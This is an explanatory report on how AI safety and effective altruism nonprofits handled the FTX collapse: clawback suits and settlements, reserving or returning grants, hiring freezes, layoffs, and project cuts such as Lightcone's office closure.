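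Goodly asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had come from the foundation, a separate nonprofit that had not gone bankrupt. In the February 2026 *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, Chief Judge Karen Owens found that the estate had alleged enough to treat the foundation and the bankrupt companies as one. The estate alleged that Bankman-Fried and his associates controlled both, funded the foundation mostly with money mixed with customers' deposits, and moved each grant from the companies through the foundation to Goodly within a single day.

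Goodly also argued that the estate had not connected the grants to the fraud. Owens disagreed, reasoning that the donations improved the insiders' reputations, which would have helped them hide the fraud and attract investors. The estate could make the same argument about almost any Future Fund grant.

Owens dismissed the estate's claim for unjust enrichment, which rests on the unfairness of keeping the money, because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. The lack of such an allegation did not defeat the clawback claims. The ruling did not decide whether Goodly has to pay, because a judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true.

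### Spending, setting aside, returning or negotiating

Suppose a group has $1.2 million in cash and spends $150,000 a month. It received $1,050,000 from FTX, of which it has spent $450,000 and still holds $600,000. How long its cash will last depends on what it decides to do about the FTX money.

| Treatment of the FTX money | Cash left to spend | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of it as available | $1,200,000 | 8 months |
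| Set aside the $600,000 not yet spent | $600,000 | 4 months |
| Also reserve $450,000 for the part already spent | $150,000 | 1 month |

If a group owes its staff two months' notice and has four months of runway, it has to give notice after two months unless new money arrives. With one month of runway, it cannot pay staff through the notice period. Reserving the full amount would mean starting to close immediately because of a repayment demand that might never come.

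If the group spends the $600,000, it keeps its staff and gains time to raise money. But the estate can demand what the group received, not just what it has left. By the time a demand arrives, the group might owe $1,050,000 and have no money to repay it.

Setting the money aside avoids this and is easy to reverse. If the estate doesn't sue before the deadline, the group can spend the money, though it may have had to work without it for two years.

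Returning the money immediately was difficult because in late 2022 nobody knew who should receive it. A grantee that sent a check to the FTX Foundation might have had to pay the estate as well. ProPublica announced on 20 December 2022 that it would return its $1.6 million and pay for its pandemic reporting from other sources. It did not reach an agreement with the estate until November 2023, once the proper recipients were clear. A group that wants to return money is better off holding it until the estate can confirm in writing that the payment settles its claim.

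A group can also negotiate with the estate. If the estate accepted half of the $1,050,000, the group in the example would pay $525,000 and have $675,000 left, enough for four and a half months. It would also have to pay lawyers, and it could not count on the estate accepting half.

The sensible course for most groups in November 2022 was to set aside unspent FTX money, use it only for bills they could not otherwise pay, and plan to negotiate over the rest. Few could afford to set aside other funds in case they had to repay FTX money they had already spent.

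### The Alignment Research Center returned its grant

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC planned to return the full amount and would set the money aside until it was clear how to do so responsibly. It said it might reconsider if customers and creditors unexpectedly got all their money back.

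ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision, because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy gave ARC a grant of the same size in November 2022, which would have covered the gap, though neither organization has said that this was its purpose. ARC thought the moral question was more complex for groups that had weaker fundraising prospects and had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

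In 2024 ARC returned its $1.25 million grant to the FTX estate, minus its legal and administrative expenses. It had set the money aside for more than a year, which is practical only for a group that can pay its staff from other sources.

### Lightcone had spent the money

By contrast, Lightcone had already spent nearly all of its FTX money or committed it in contracts by the time FTX failed, according to Habryka. It had received about $4 million in FTX grants during 2022. Most had gone to LessWrong, the related AI Alignment Forum and the shared offices that Lightcone later closed.

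Lightcone had also just bought a hotel in Berkeley, which it was turning into a conference venue called Lighthaven. After paying for the renovation in early 2023, it ran out of money and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year.

Lightcone tried to raise money specifically to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large supporter, gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000 out of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said this was more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. A commenter pointed out that it was only about 17.5 cents per dollar of the grants. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer.

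On 13 May 2024 the FTX estate sued for $4.9 million. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the defendants as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation. CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024), the $4.9 million consisted of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totalling $2.9 million.

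The two sides disagreed about $1 million of this, which FTX had put down as a deposit on the hotel. The estate called it a loan that Lightcone never repaid. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money. An escrow company, which holds money for both sides during a property sale, was due to return the deposit to FTX when the sale closed on 4 November 2022. A week later FTX was bankrupt, and the escrow company could not reach anyone there. Without the deposit, the estate's figure comes to $3.9 million, close to the amount Lightcone acknowledged receiving.

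The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored it for months in 2023 and had responded only after the estate went to court in October to demand information. Habryka conceded that some letters had gone unanswered. He had spent several months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and as far as he could recall, every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle such claims yet and because the estate would use anything he said against Lightcone. He later thought this advice had been something of a mistake.

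Habryka had also taken a risk by discussing the money in public. A reader of Lightcone's appeal for donations, *Lightcone Infrastructure is looking for funding*, warned that his openness might encourage people to sue. Habryka replied that he had thought about this for a few hours and discussed it with CFAR.

Lightcone's legal status as part of CFAR made matters worse, because the estate wrote to CFAR and did not distinguish between CFAR and its projects. A claim over one project's grant can therefore threaten money that the project's sponsor needs for its other work. The estate also sued a separate corporation, with $50 in the bank and no past activity, that Habryka had set up for future projects.

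In July 2024 Lightcone asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed", according to Lever (2024), in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*. By the end of the year the parties had settled for $1.7 million, according to Lightcone's own account in Habryka's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), which describes the sum as around half of what Lightcone had received. Legal fees took another 15%, or about $600,000, bringing the total cost to roughly $2.3 million, more than three times what Lightcone had first offered.

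Lightcone could not pay the $1.7 million settlement itself, so Jaan Tallinn, who is SFF's main donor, and SFF's parent organization advanced the money. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone in future until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

The legal defense also took most of Habryka's energy for a year. He had wanted to create a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that had closed, but the suit made Lightcone poorly suited to host it.

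Lightcone could not have set money aside as ARC did, because it had almost none left. It could have answered the estate sooner, but there is no way to know whether that would have made the settlement cheaper.

### What other recipients paid

Effective Ventures (EV), the umbrella organization that then housed CEA and other effective altruism projects, settled without a lawsuit. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that in November 2023 FTX asked the court to approve a deal in which EV's US charity would pay more than $22.5 million. EV's UK charity paid another $4,246,503 after taking independent legal advice, according to a statement by Britain's charity regulator quoted in *Habryka's quick takes*. Together the two charities paid about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

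EV repaid all the FTX money it received in 2022. Lightcone fought the claim and repaid less than half of its grants, though legal fees brought its total cost to nearly 60% of them. Lightcone's lower cost doesn't show that fighting is the better strategy, because Lightcone could not have paid in full, and an estate has less reason to accept a discount from a charity that can.

Small grantees had some reason to hope that the estate would not sue them. When it sought approval for the US settlement, the estate told the court that suing many of the smaller groups that had received grants through EV would cost too much to be worthwhile, and that these groups might have extra legal defenses as indirect recipients. A year later, though, it sued Goodly over $685,000, so a group with a direct grant of several hundred thousand dollars could not assume it was too small to pursue.

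Outside AI safety, the estate has both settled and dropped suits over donations. Wittenberg (2024), in *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*, reported a proposed $16 million settlement in January 2024. In July 2025 FTX agreed to dismiss suits against six political organizations over about $28.75 million (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). Those organizations may still have paid something, because suits can end this way after a private settlement.

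### Who should bear the loss

The moral case for returning the money is that FTX had no right to give it away. Its customers had deposited money to trade with, not to pay for research. They had acted in good faith too, and a charity that keeps the money makes them pay for its work without their consent. One commenter in the Lightcone discussion added that the money a charity spent had at least helped its mission, while the victims had gained nothing.

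The argument for returning FTX money is strongest when the money is unspent. A group that returns an unspent grant is roughly where it would have been if FTX had never offered one, apart from the plans it made in the meantime.

Repaying money that is already spent can leave a group worse off than if it had never received the grant. The group in the example above has $600,000 from other donors. Repaying the $450,000 of FTX money it has spent would use three quarters of that, which was given for other purposes. The group might then have to close, although nobody there knew of the fraud. Closing would use up cash, so the creditors could also get less than they would have from a settlement. Habryka said he would probably have returned the money proactively if Lightcone had been in a position to do so.

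FTX's grantees received a large sum in total, and EV alone repaid almost 60 times $450,000. A defender of the group might point out that $450,000 comes to less than $4.50 for each of FTX's more than 100,000 creditors, but every grantee could make the same argument about its own grant.

Habryka thought bankruptcy law treats nonprofits badly, and suggested extending the 1998 exception to cover gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter doubted this would have helped Lightcone, because the exception gives no protection when the donor intended to defraud its creditors. A much shorter look-back period would have helped, but it would also encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to causes they liked before it went under. The commenter was more willing to excuse donations by individuals who cannot pay their debts than donations by insolvent companies. They also thought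 it better to teach nonprofits about the risk than to protect them at creditors' expense.

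## Hiring, job offers and pay

Whatever a group did about its FTX money, it also had to decide how many people it could afford to employ. It could leave a planned role unadvertised, stop a recruitment round, withdraw an offer, let a temporary contract run out, cut pay or dismiss staff. All of these except a pay cut save a whole salary, so their monthly savings are similar. The options differ much more in how much they harm people and how easily the organization can reverse them.

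Between January and November 2022, Rethink Priorities spent about $721,000 on 54.5 person-months of research by its General Longtermism team, or about $13,200 per person per month. About a quarter of this was operations overhead, most of which the organization would still have to pay if one post stayed empty. Direct costs were about $9,900 per person per month.

The table uses an invented researcher who costs $10,000 a month, including $7,000 in salary, and counts savings over six months. In this example, a new person could start in one month if recruitment is under way and in two if it has not begun. The temporary contract has two months left, and the notice period is two months.

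| Decision | Saving over six months | Harm to the person | Cost to the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a role unadvertised | $40,000 | Nobody has applied yet | The work waits |
| Stop a recruitment round | $50,000 | Applicants lose the time they spent | Staff lose the time they spent, and good candidates go elsewhere |
| Withdraw an offer | $50,000, less any compensation | The person may have resigned, moved or refused another job | Damaged reputation and perhaps a legal claim |
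| Let a contract run out | $40,000 | The person loses a job they knew might end | A trained researcher leaves |
| Cut pay by 10% | $4,200 | Lower income for the same work | Staff with better offers may leave |
| Dismiss someone | $40,000, less any severance pay | The person loses a job they thought was secure | Lost knowledge, worried colleagues and the cost of hiring again later |

### The pause at Rethink Priorities

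On 23 November 2022, Rethink Priorities announced that it planned no layoffs or salary cuts (Rowe, Wildeford and Davis, 2022, *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*). It had "mainly paused" further hiring for its General Longtermism, Special Projects and Surveys teams, the three whose plans had partly relied on FTX funding.

Rethink Priorities hired 32 people in 2022, which brought it to 58 permanent staff (Rethink Priorities, 2022). Its longtermism department grew from three people to 19, including temporary fellows and contractors. To start 2023 with 18 months of reserves, the organization needed to raise another $5.3 million if it stayed the same size, or $8.3 million if it was to grow by 25% during the year. Giving up that growth reduced its fundraising target by $3 million.

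Rethink Priorities could avoid harsher measures because it had savings. In its review of 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) forecast that it would take in about $11.7 million that year, spend $11.4 million and end with assets of $10.3 million. It must have started the year with about $10 million, enough for roughly ten months at that rate of spending, although donors may have restricted some of the money. Its General Longtermism team had enough non-FTX money to last until the end of 2023.

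That team had another reason to wait. It had been looking for "megaprojects", projects that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Linch Zhang, who led the team, thought funders had become much less interested in these, and had not yet settled on a new strategy. If the team had hired immediately, it might have chosen people for work it was about to drop.

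A hiring freeze doesn't lengthen a runway that is already too short. Suppose a group has $600,000 and spends $100,000 a month. Hiring two researchers at $10,000 a month each would shorten its runway from six months to five. A freeze would preserve the six months, but the group would have to cut existing spending or raise money to get more.

A hiring freeze leaves work undone. Rethink Priorities said it would have to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found new funders. The delay could be fairly short for a group waiting on Open Philanthropy, because Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy was likely to fund many of the groups affected by its pause within three months. Such a group could leave a position vacant until February 2023 and then decide whether to fill it.

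### Exceptions to the freeze

Rethink Priorities was already recruiting for its Special Projects team when FTX failed, and it decided to finish that hiring round. The team supports projects that Rethink Priorities fiscally sponsors, and it needed people to assess and take on new ones.

These posts also drew less on the organization's own funds than research posts did, because the sponsored projects raised their own money and their budgets included a charge for the Special Projects team's work. In 2023 the team supported 11 outside organizations and initiatives that together spent $5.1 million. The arrangement still carried some risk, because the projects depended on a pool of funders that had just lost one of its largest members.

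The later an employer stops a hiring round, the more applicants lose. Rethink Priorities asked applicants for one research job in 2023 to spend no more than an hour on the main application questions. If 200 people apply for a job like that and the employer stops after the first stage, the applicants lose up to 200 hours in total, but none should have resigned from a job yet. By the final interviews, a few candidates may each have spent several days on tests and may be delaying answers to other employers. An employer that is unsure of its funding can still finish choosing and tell the best candidate that an offer depends on a particular grant, so the candidate knows not to resign until the grant arrives.

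In December 2022, during the freeze, Rethink Priorities (2022) advertised for a chief of staff, a fundraiser and a communications strategist. The fundraiser would earn $80,155 to $115,235 and look for donors able to give at least $100,000 a year. If an employee costs about twice their salary, the post would pay for itself once it brought in two or three such donors. Hiring a fundraiser was therefore a reasonable exception to the freeze for an organization that had just lost a funder, provided it could afford to wait for the results.

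The case for hiring a chief of staff, at $117,000 to $122,000, was less direct. Rethink Priorities said it was opening these roles to help it grow, and it still hoped to grow in 2023. Researchers on a paused team might reasonably have asked why the money could not pay for a colleague instead. A manager who makes exceptions to a hiring freeze needs a rule that staff can check, such as hiring only for jobs that bring in money or that another organization funds.

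### Whether the paused roles opened

Peter Wildeford, one of the organization's leaders, told a forum reader that it had planned to open some longtermism research roles the following month but would now pause them. He expected to open them later in 2023.

This seems to have partly come true. By early June 2023 Rethink Priorities was recruiting a compute governance researcher to study how control over the computing power needed for advanced AI could make its development safer. The permanent post paid $69,000 to $114,000 a year. It was in the AI Governance and Strategy team, which was part of the longtermism department but not one of the three teams in the freeze announcement. Rethink Priorities did not say whether this was one of the roles it had paused.

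The General Longtermism team recovered more slowly. It renamed itself the Existential Security team in spring 2023. In that year's strategy, Rethink Priorities (2023) called funding the main bottleneck for the team's hiring. The team hoped to expand significantly through a recruitment round, probably in the third quarter, but there is no clear public record that the round took place. It had seven people at the end of 2022, including three temporary fellows, and five when it later sought funding for one new fellow.

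Rethink Priorities as a whole kept growing in 2023, but more slowly. It made 14 new hires, fewer than half as many as in 2022, and expected to finish the year with 72 permanent staff, 24% more than a year earlier. This was almost exactly the moderate growth it had described in November 2022. In its next appeal, Rethink Priorities (2023) called 2023 "a hard year for fundraising" and warned that it might have to reduce team meetings and staff training. Its plan for moderate growth in 2024 was only about 15%, and it lowered its reserve target from 18 months to 12.

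### Hiring at other organizations

The career-advice group 80,000 Hours (2023), which helps people find work on problems including AI risk, still planned to expand after FTX's collapse. It had grown from 14 full-time staff to 25 in two years, and in March 2023 it planned to add 12 people that year, an increase of roughly 50%. It was also trying to raise more money, and expected the amount to depend heavily on the state of funding. Its chief executive, Howie Lempel, had already gone on leave because of the collapse to run Effective Ventures' UK charity.

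80,000 Hours later reported that its headcount grew by 53% between 2022 and 2024. It may have reached its target in 2023 and then stayed about the same size, or it may have taken two years to grow as much as it had planned to in one.

CEA was more cautious and postponed as much hiring as it could in 2023. It was also waiting for a new chief executive, so FTX was probably not the only reason. CEA did not plan to replace several people who had left the EA Forum team, although it hired one person to work on the forum's content. It expected its total staff to grow again in 2024.

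An organization that doesn't replace departing employees lowers its current spending without dismissing anyone, whereas one that doesn't advertise a new role only avoids an increase. But the organization doesn't choose who leaves. A group that needs to save two salaries might lose its only accountant and its best researcher, and then have to recruit despite its hiring freeze.

Redwood Research probably lost more FTX money than most AI safety nonprofits. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* puts the Future Fund grant that Redwood never received at $6.6 million. That is nearly a third of the roughly $21 million the lab is known to have received from other funders for its research and for Constellation, the shared office it ran. It is unclear from public sources whether the loss changed Redwood's hiring.

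### Withdrawn offers

No AI safety organization is publicly known to have withdrawn a job offer because of FTX. This is only weak evidence that none did, because both sides have reasons to keep quiet. An employer gains nothing by announcing that it withdrew an offer. The candidate is looking for work in a small field, where the same employer may be hiring next year and a few funders support most of the other employers. If the employer pays compensation, it may also ask for confidentiality.

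A candidate whose job offer is withdrawn can lose the job, the alternative they turned down and, if they are on a visa, possibly the right to stay in the country. Earlier in 2022, the crypto exchange Coinbase withdrew an offer from Ashutosh Ukey, a machine learning researcher who had chosen it over a PhD program at the University of Illinois. Futurism quoted him as saying that he had been about to start work under a US visa program that allowed him only a limited number of days of unemployment.

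What the employer owes depends on the country and the terms of the offer. Most US jobs are at will, meaning either side can end them at any time, so a candidate usually cannot claim the salary they would have earned. However, many US courts apply promissory estoppel, a rule that may require someone who makes a promise to compensate a person who reasonably relied on it.

In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled for a pharmacist who had resigned from his job and turned down another to accept a post that Group Health then gave to someone else. The court based his damages mainly on what he had lost by leaving his old job and refusing the other offer. Courts in some other states are less generous. In Britain, a candidate who accepts an unconditional offer normally has a contract, and an employer that then withdraws the offer may owe pay for the notice period.

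Compensation can use up much of the saving. Suppose the invented researcher in the table resigned from a job that paid $6,000 a month and needs four months to find another, losing $24,000. If the employer covers that loss, it saves $26,000 over six months instead of $50,000, before any legal fees. It could often do better by delaying the start date until a funder decides or by offering a shorter contract, if the candidate can accept either.

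Future Fund grantees faced much the same problem as people with withdrawn offers. Zhang had also been a regrantor for the fund and had recommended 16 grants to ten people and groups. He wrote that he felt "rather sorry" for unintentionally causing large changes in some recipients' work and lives, and he tried to contact all of them to offer help. Anyone who had left a job for one of these grants had no employer to ask for notice pay.

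### Temporary contracts

A freeze on outside recruitment can leave room to keep people who are already there. Three research fellows joined Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team in September 2022. The organization's fellowships usually lasted five months, so theirs would have ended around February 2023, during the freeze. Letting them end would have broken no promise, and the fellows would have had time to prepare, but at least two of the three later moved into other research posts at Rethink Priorities.

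The fellowships also show why the saving is larger than the salary. When the Existential Security team sought $61,000 for one new fellow in 2023, a reader asked why a short junior post cost so much. Ben Snodin, who led the team, replied that five months' salary was $28,750 (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The rest would cover taxes, travel, equipment, management and operations, plus some extra so the team could keep the fellow for longer, because he thought it would be a shame if a fellow had to leave only for lack of money.

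Organizations that let contracts run out can also lose future staff. Rethink Priorities used its fellowships partly to train people new to the field, and former fellows had gone on to work at CEA, the grant adviser Founders Pledge and an AI safety training program. An organization that ends such posts saves money within months, but it and others in the field may not notice the shortage of experienced candidates until a year or two later.

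### Pay cuts and layoffs

Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk took voluntary pay cuts, while Rethink Priorities ruled out any cuts. Rethink Priorities calculated each salary from experience and job level, and refused to negotiate because it wanted people in similar jobs to get similar pay. Voluntary cuts would have worked against that aim anyway, since those who volunteered would have earned less than others in similar jobs.

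Layoffs that an AI safety nonprofit publicly blamed on FTX are hard to find. One reason for an organization to try other savings first is that layoffs may not make its cash last much longer. If the invented nonprofit from the inventory, which has $550,000 in cash and spends $125,000 a month, dismissed three researchers who cost $10,000 a month each, its cash would last about 5.8 months instead of 4.4, before counting any severance.

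| When it gives two months' notice | Cash left when the notice ends | Spending after that | Total runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $300,000 | $95,000 a month | 5.2 months |
| After two months | $50,000 | $95,000 a month | 4.5 months |
| Never | – | $125,000 a month | 4.4 months |

Laying off three people immediately would extend the nonprofit's runway by about three weeks, but waiting two months to do it would extend it by only about four days. Severance pay would reduce both gains.

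A group with little cash that lays people off in November may find in January that a funder would have paid for them, but if it waits for the funder, layoffs will come too late to save it. When no replacement grant is likely, early layoffs are cheaper and also fairer to staff, because those who leave get their full notice and the rest are more likely to keep their jobs.

Individual grantees could lose their whole income without notice. High Impact Professionals' *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (2022) invited them to join a directory that the group would share with employers. The video project Rational Animations replied that it might hire contractors, but warned that anyone who needed a job quickly should not wait for its answer. Its own funding was certain only until about March. Five months later, a reader asked how many people had found jobs through the service. High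 Impact Professionals had shared the directory with many interested organizations but didn't know whether any had hired from it.

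## Choosing which projects and programs to keep

Hiring freezes and budget cuts left organizations with less staff time than their plans required, so managers had to decide which work to stop. No AI safety nonprofit has published the criteria it used after FTX failed, but some explained individual decisions. Their explanations suggest five considerations: how much more a project would cost, whether its funding could be used for anything else, whether it would survive a pause, whether someone else would do it, and whether it had made sense only when money was plentiful.

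### Sorting the projects

A project's past cost is a poor guide to how much an organization would save by stopping it. Suppose a workshop has already cost $60,000 and needs another $80,000, but the organizer would owe the venue $50,000 of that even after canceling. Canceling would then save $30,000. The organizer should ask whether that $30,000 would do more good elsewhere, and ignore the $60,000 that has already been spent.

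Cutting some projects frees no money for other work, because a donor has restricted the funds to one purpose. One example from late 2023 is AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers to the field work in teams on research projects. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, its organizers' appeal for donations, the program had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for participants' stipends but nothing for organizers' salaries. The organizers could not spend the stipend money on salaries without the donor's permission.

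Stopping a project funded by a restricted grant can even shorten an organization's runway. If a $120,000 grant covers $100,000 of research and $20,000 of the office rent, an organization that drops the research also loses the $20,000 and has to pay that rent from its other funds.

A nonprofit can usually set a half-written paper aside for a year, but a team is unlikely to wait that long, so a manager who calls a program "paused" should be able to name the people who would restart it. When AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, closed down, a commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* attributed the closure entirely to a lack of funding and warned that restarting would be hard because unpaid people tend to quit and move on. The commenter did not mention FTX.

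It also helps to find out whether another group would take over the work. When money is short across the field, this means asking directly, because two groups that run similar courses may each cancel theirs, assuming the other will continue.

The last consideration, whether a project was planned on the assumption that money would be plentiful, matters most before the main expense has been paid. Lightcone bought the building for Lighthaven, its conference venue, just before the bankruptcy. After that, the useful comparison was between the cost of finishing the renovation and what the building would sell for as a run-down hotel with water damage. Habryka later guessed that no funder would have taken the risk of backing Lighthaven if FTX had never existed, but that the venue had turned out to be worth its cost.

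### Rethink Priorities and the megaprojects

Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team had the plan that most clearly depended on a richer movement, since its stated purpose was to help create megaprojects. In the team's review of 2022, Zhang estimated, though not rigorously, that the money available to effective altruism had shrunk to roughly a quarter of its level at the start of the year, because technology shares had fallen and FTX had failed. If a movement's giving falls from $1 billion a year to $250 million, a $200 million project goes from taking a fifth of a year's giving to taking four fifths.

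The team had spent much of the year deciding which megaprojects to research further. It collected several hundred ideas, then cut them to slightly more than 100 by removing duplicates, vague proposals and ideas that would not scale. Staff scored each remaining idea on its impact at full scale, tractability, possible harms, cost and fit with the team. The scoring model was almost ready to publish when the FTX money disappeared, and Zhang thought it had become less useful. Reweighting cost would not have fully fixed it, because the team had already discarded many of the small ideas that a poorer movement could afford.

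Zhang had looked for someone to lead work on civilizational shelters, which would help some people survive a catastrophe, and had recommended grants to two people exploring it. He now thought that preliminary research was still useful but that building shelters no longer met longtermist funders' standard. Money was short, and he also expected advanced AI sooner, which made it more urgent to spend on other things.

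The team kept several projects, although its review described a "reorienting" of its work. It had finished 13 of 20 planned "speedruns", studies of about ten hours each, and intended to publish several of them. To choose which, it asked whether publication would do some good directly, whether the ideas were new or underrated, and whether writing them up would take too much time or risk spreading mistakes. It also continued its research on cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light and on support for independent researchers. The team still planned to run Condor Camp, which it had created to recruit talented Brazilian students, but needed outside donors to fund it.

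Zhang saw two leading options for the team in 2023. It could keep researching new longtermist projects, with more attention to small and cost-effective ones, or join Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team and study how to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Money from other funders gave Zhang's team time to choose.

FTX's collapse sped up this change but did not start it. The team had already moved towards smaller projects, partly because good ones were easier to find and partly because its members preferred them. It had also received criticism of the whole idea of megaprojects. A manager who attributed the change to FTX alone might return to megaprojects when a new billionaire donor appeared, and have the same problems again.

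### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley on 24 March 2023, for reasons that had even less to do with money. It had opened them in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, and for members of the effective altruism community and the rationalist community, which is interested in how people can reason better. Three organizations had their main office there: AI Impacts, Encultured and the AI safety research group FAR AI. SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, also used the space. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices in all, including guests and partygoers.

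The offices provided workspace, food and drink, and cost about $1.4 million a year.

| Cost | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Lightcone staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 |
| Total | $116,250 | $1,395,000 |

A commenter calculated a total of $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year, by adding the yearly cost of staff time to the monthly costs. This overstates the total by almost 60%.

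Lightcone thought it was paying about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It had started in a WeWork, a commercial shared office, because it could open there within three weeks and did not yet know whether anyone wanted the space. It then stayed for about a year while it looked for a permanent home, often wanting to be able to leave within two months. Roughly $23,000 of the $70,000 monthly rent paid for this flexibility. If the rent was constant, Lightcone paid about $1.4 million over 20 months. A two-year lease at the lower rate would have cost about $1.1 million, even with the last four months empty. Nobody could have known in 2021 that the lease would be cheaper, and one signed in mid-2022 would have left Lightcone paying for an empty office for more than a year.

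#### Why Lightcone closed them

Habryka had supported the offices because he assumed the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and that helping it grow would therefore do good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX failed. In an October 2022 list, he worried that much AI safety research was hard to tell apart from work that made AI more powerful, that talking about the dangers of AI had encouraged people to race to build it, and that the offices had created a social hierarchy he disliked.

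The collapse strengthened these doubts. Habryka saw FTX as an extreme result of habits he thought were common in the community, including a poor relationship to honesty and aggressive plans justified by their expected good effects. By 26 January 2023, when Lightcone told the offices' users about the closure, he thought growing the community was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the effort and money.

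His colleague Ben Pace, who wrote the announcement, shared many of these concerns and also had practical ones. Lightcone was now running two sites, and Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at a site to understand how it was working. An office was hard to experiment with because its users mainly wanted a reliable place to work. Some SERI MATS participants had stayed for two and a half months, and Pace would have preferred to meet people at a four-day workshop and invest further in the best of them. He also thought the offices had produced few collaborations between people who did not already know each other well.

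Pace had often invited people because of their standing in the community, and one sign of standing was major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. He no longer trusted that standing as evidence that their work was good.

Pace told a commenter that cost had little to do with the decision to close the Lightcone offices, and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying at the same price. There is still some reason to suspect a budget cut, because FTX grants had helped pay for the offices and Lightcone ran short of cash in early 2023 after renovating its hotel. But Lightcone had originally planned to move the offices into the hotel, which would have continued the program, and Habryka chose to make a clean break instead. He probably would not have changed his mind if offered $1.4 million, which would have been enough to save the program if it had closed for lack of money.

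This account comes from the people who made the decision, and Pace was only predicting what Open Philanthropy would do. Habryka's list is better evidence because he wrote it before the collapse, when he had no lost FTX money to explain.

#### What replaced them

Lightcone gave users eight weeks' notice, which it thought was long enough to avoid disrupting SERI MATS mentorships. Pace spent about 45 minutes interviewing each of the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other users to find out how the closure would affect them. For anyone who wanted to stay, Lightcone offered an introduction to WeWork, which charged $1,000 to $6,000 a month for a room there.

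FAR AI opened a replacement, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley the same month. Open Philanthropy gave it $280,000, which would have covered less than two and a half months of the old offices' costs. When FAR AI published *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023), the space had about 30 members, mostly from four organizations, and ran at cost or a slight loss. FAR AI aimed to have members cover the full cost. Membership reached about 40 by the end of the year (*What's New at FAR.AI*, 2023). Open Philanthropy later committed another $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives.

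If growing the community was harmful, as Habryka argued, closing the offices prevented little of the harm, because a resident organization quickly found money for another space. One commenter made this point and added that the new money came from the same pool of funders. Another objected that the offices helped some areas much more than others, and that particular community-building projects could do good even if the community as a whole did harm. Pace's practical reasons for closing the offices are stronger. FAR AI could run an office, and Lightcone's staff were free to work on something nobody else was doing.

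### The argument against half speed

In the same discussion, the commenter who had miscalculated the costs wondered whether Lightcone had spent too much on something that was only somewhat good. Pace replied that "the correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed". Although Lightcone already expected to do something quite different after the offices' last six months, he thought it had been right to keep paying for them in full during that time because each month was still worth its cost.

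A simple calculation supports Pace. Suppose a program costs $110,000 a month. There is a 60% chance that it does good worth $300,000 a month, and a 40% chance that it does harm worth $100,000. Its expected value is:

0.6 × $300,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 − $110,000 = $30,000 a month

If running the program at half size halves the good, the harm and the cost, the half-size program has an expected value of $15,000. If the chance that the program does good is only 50%, the expected loss is $10,000 a month at full size and $5,000 at half size, so closing it is better. Under these assumptions, running at half size is never the best choice, however unsure the manager is.

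The conclusion changes if the first part of the spending produces most of the benefit. Suppose half the budget buys 70% of the benefit and causes half of the harm. In the 60% case, the smaller program is worth $126,000 − $20,000 − $55,000 = $51,000 a month, more than the full version. AI Safety Camp's budgets suggest that some programs work like this. A normal online edition would cost $313,000, but the organizers thought they could run a basic one for $58,000, without stipends, continuing support for teams or time for evaluation. They later ran their tenth edition on a budget of this kind.

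Fixed costs have the opposite effect. If half the desks in an office are empty but the rent stays the same, the organization loses half the benefit and saves little except on food.

A second commenter objected to Pace's argument because the same money could have supported more people elsewhere. The commenter assumed that 30 people worked in the offices full time and would be a third less productive without them, so the offices added the equivalent of ten people. The commenter estimated that the money could instead support 50 people doing AI safety work in Europe, at $3,700 a month each for salary, lodging and office space. That estimate used the mistaken $185,000 cost. The correct cost would support about 31 people at the commenter's rate, or about 17 at the $7,000 a month that AI Safety Camp budgeted for each organizer's salary.

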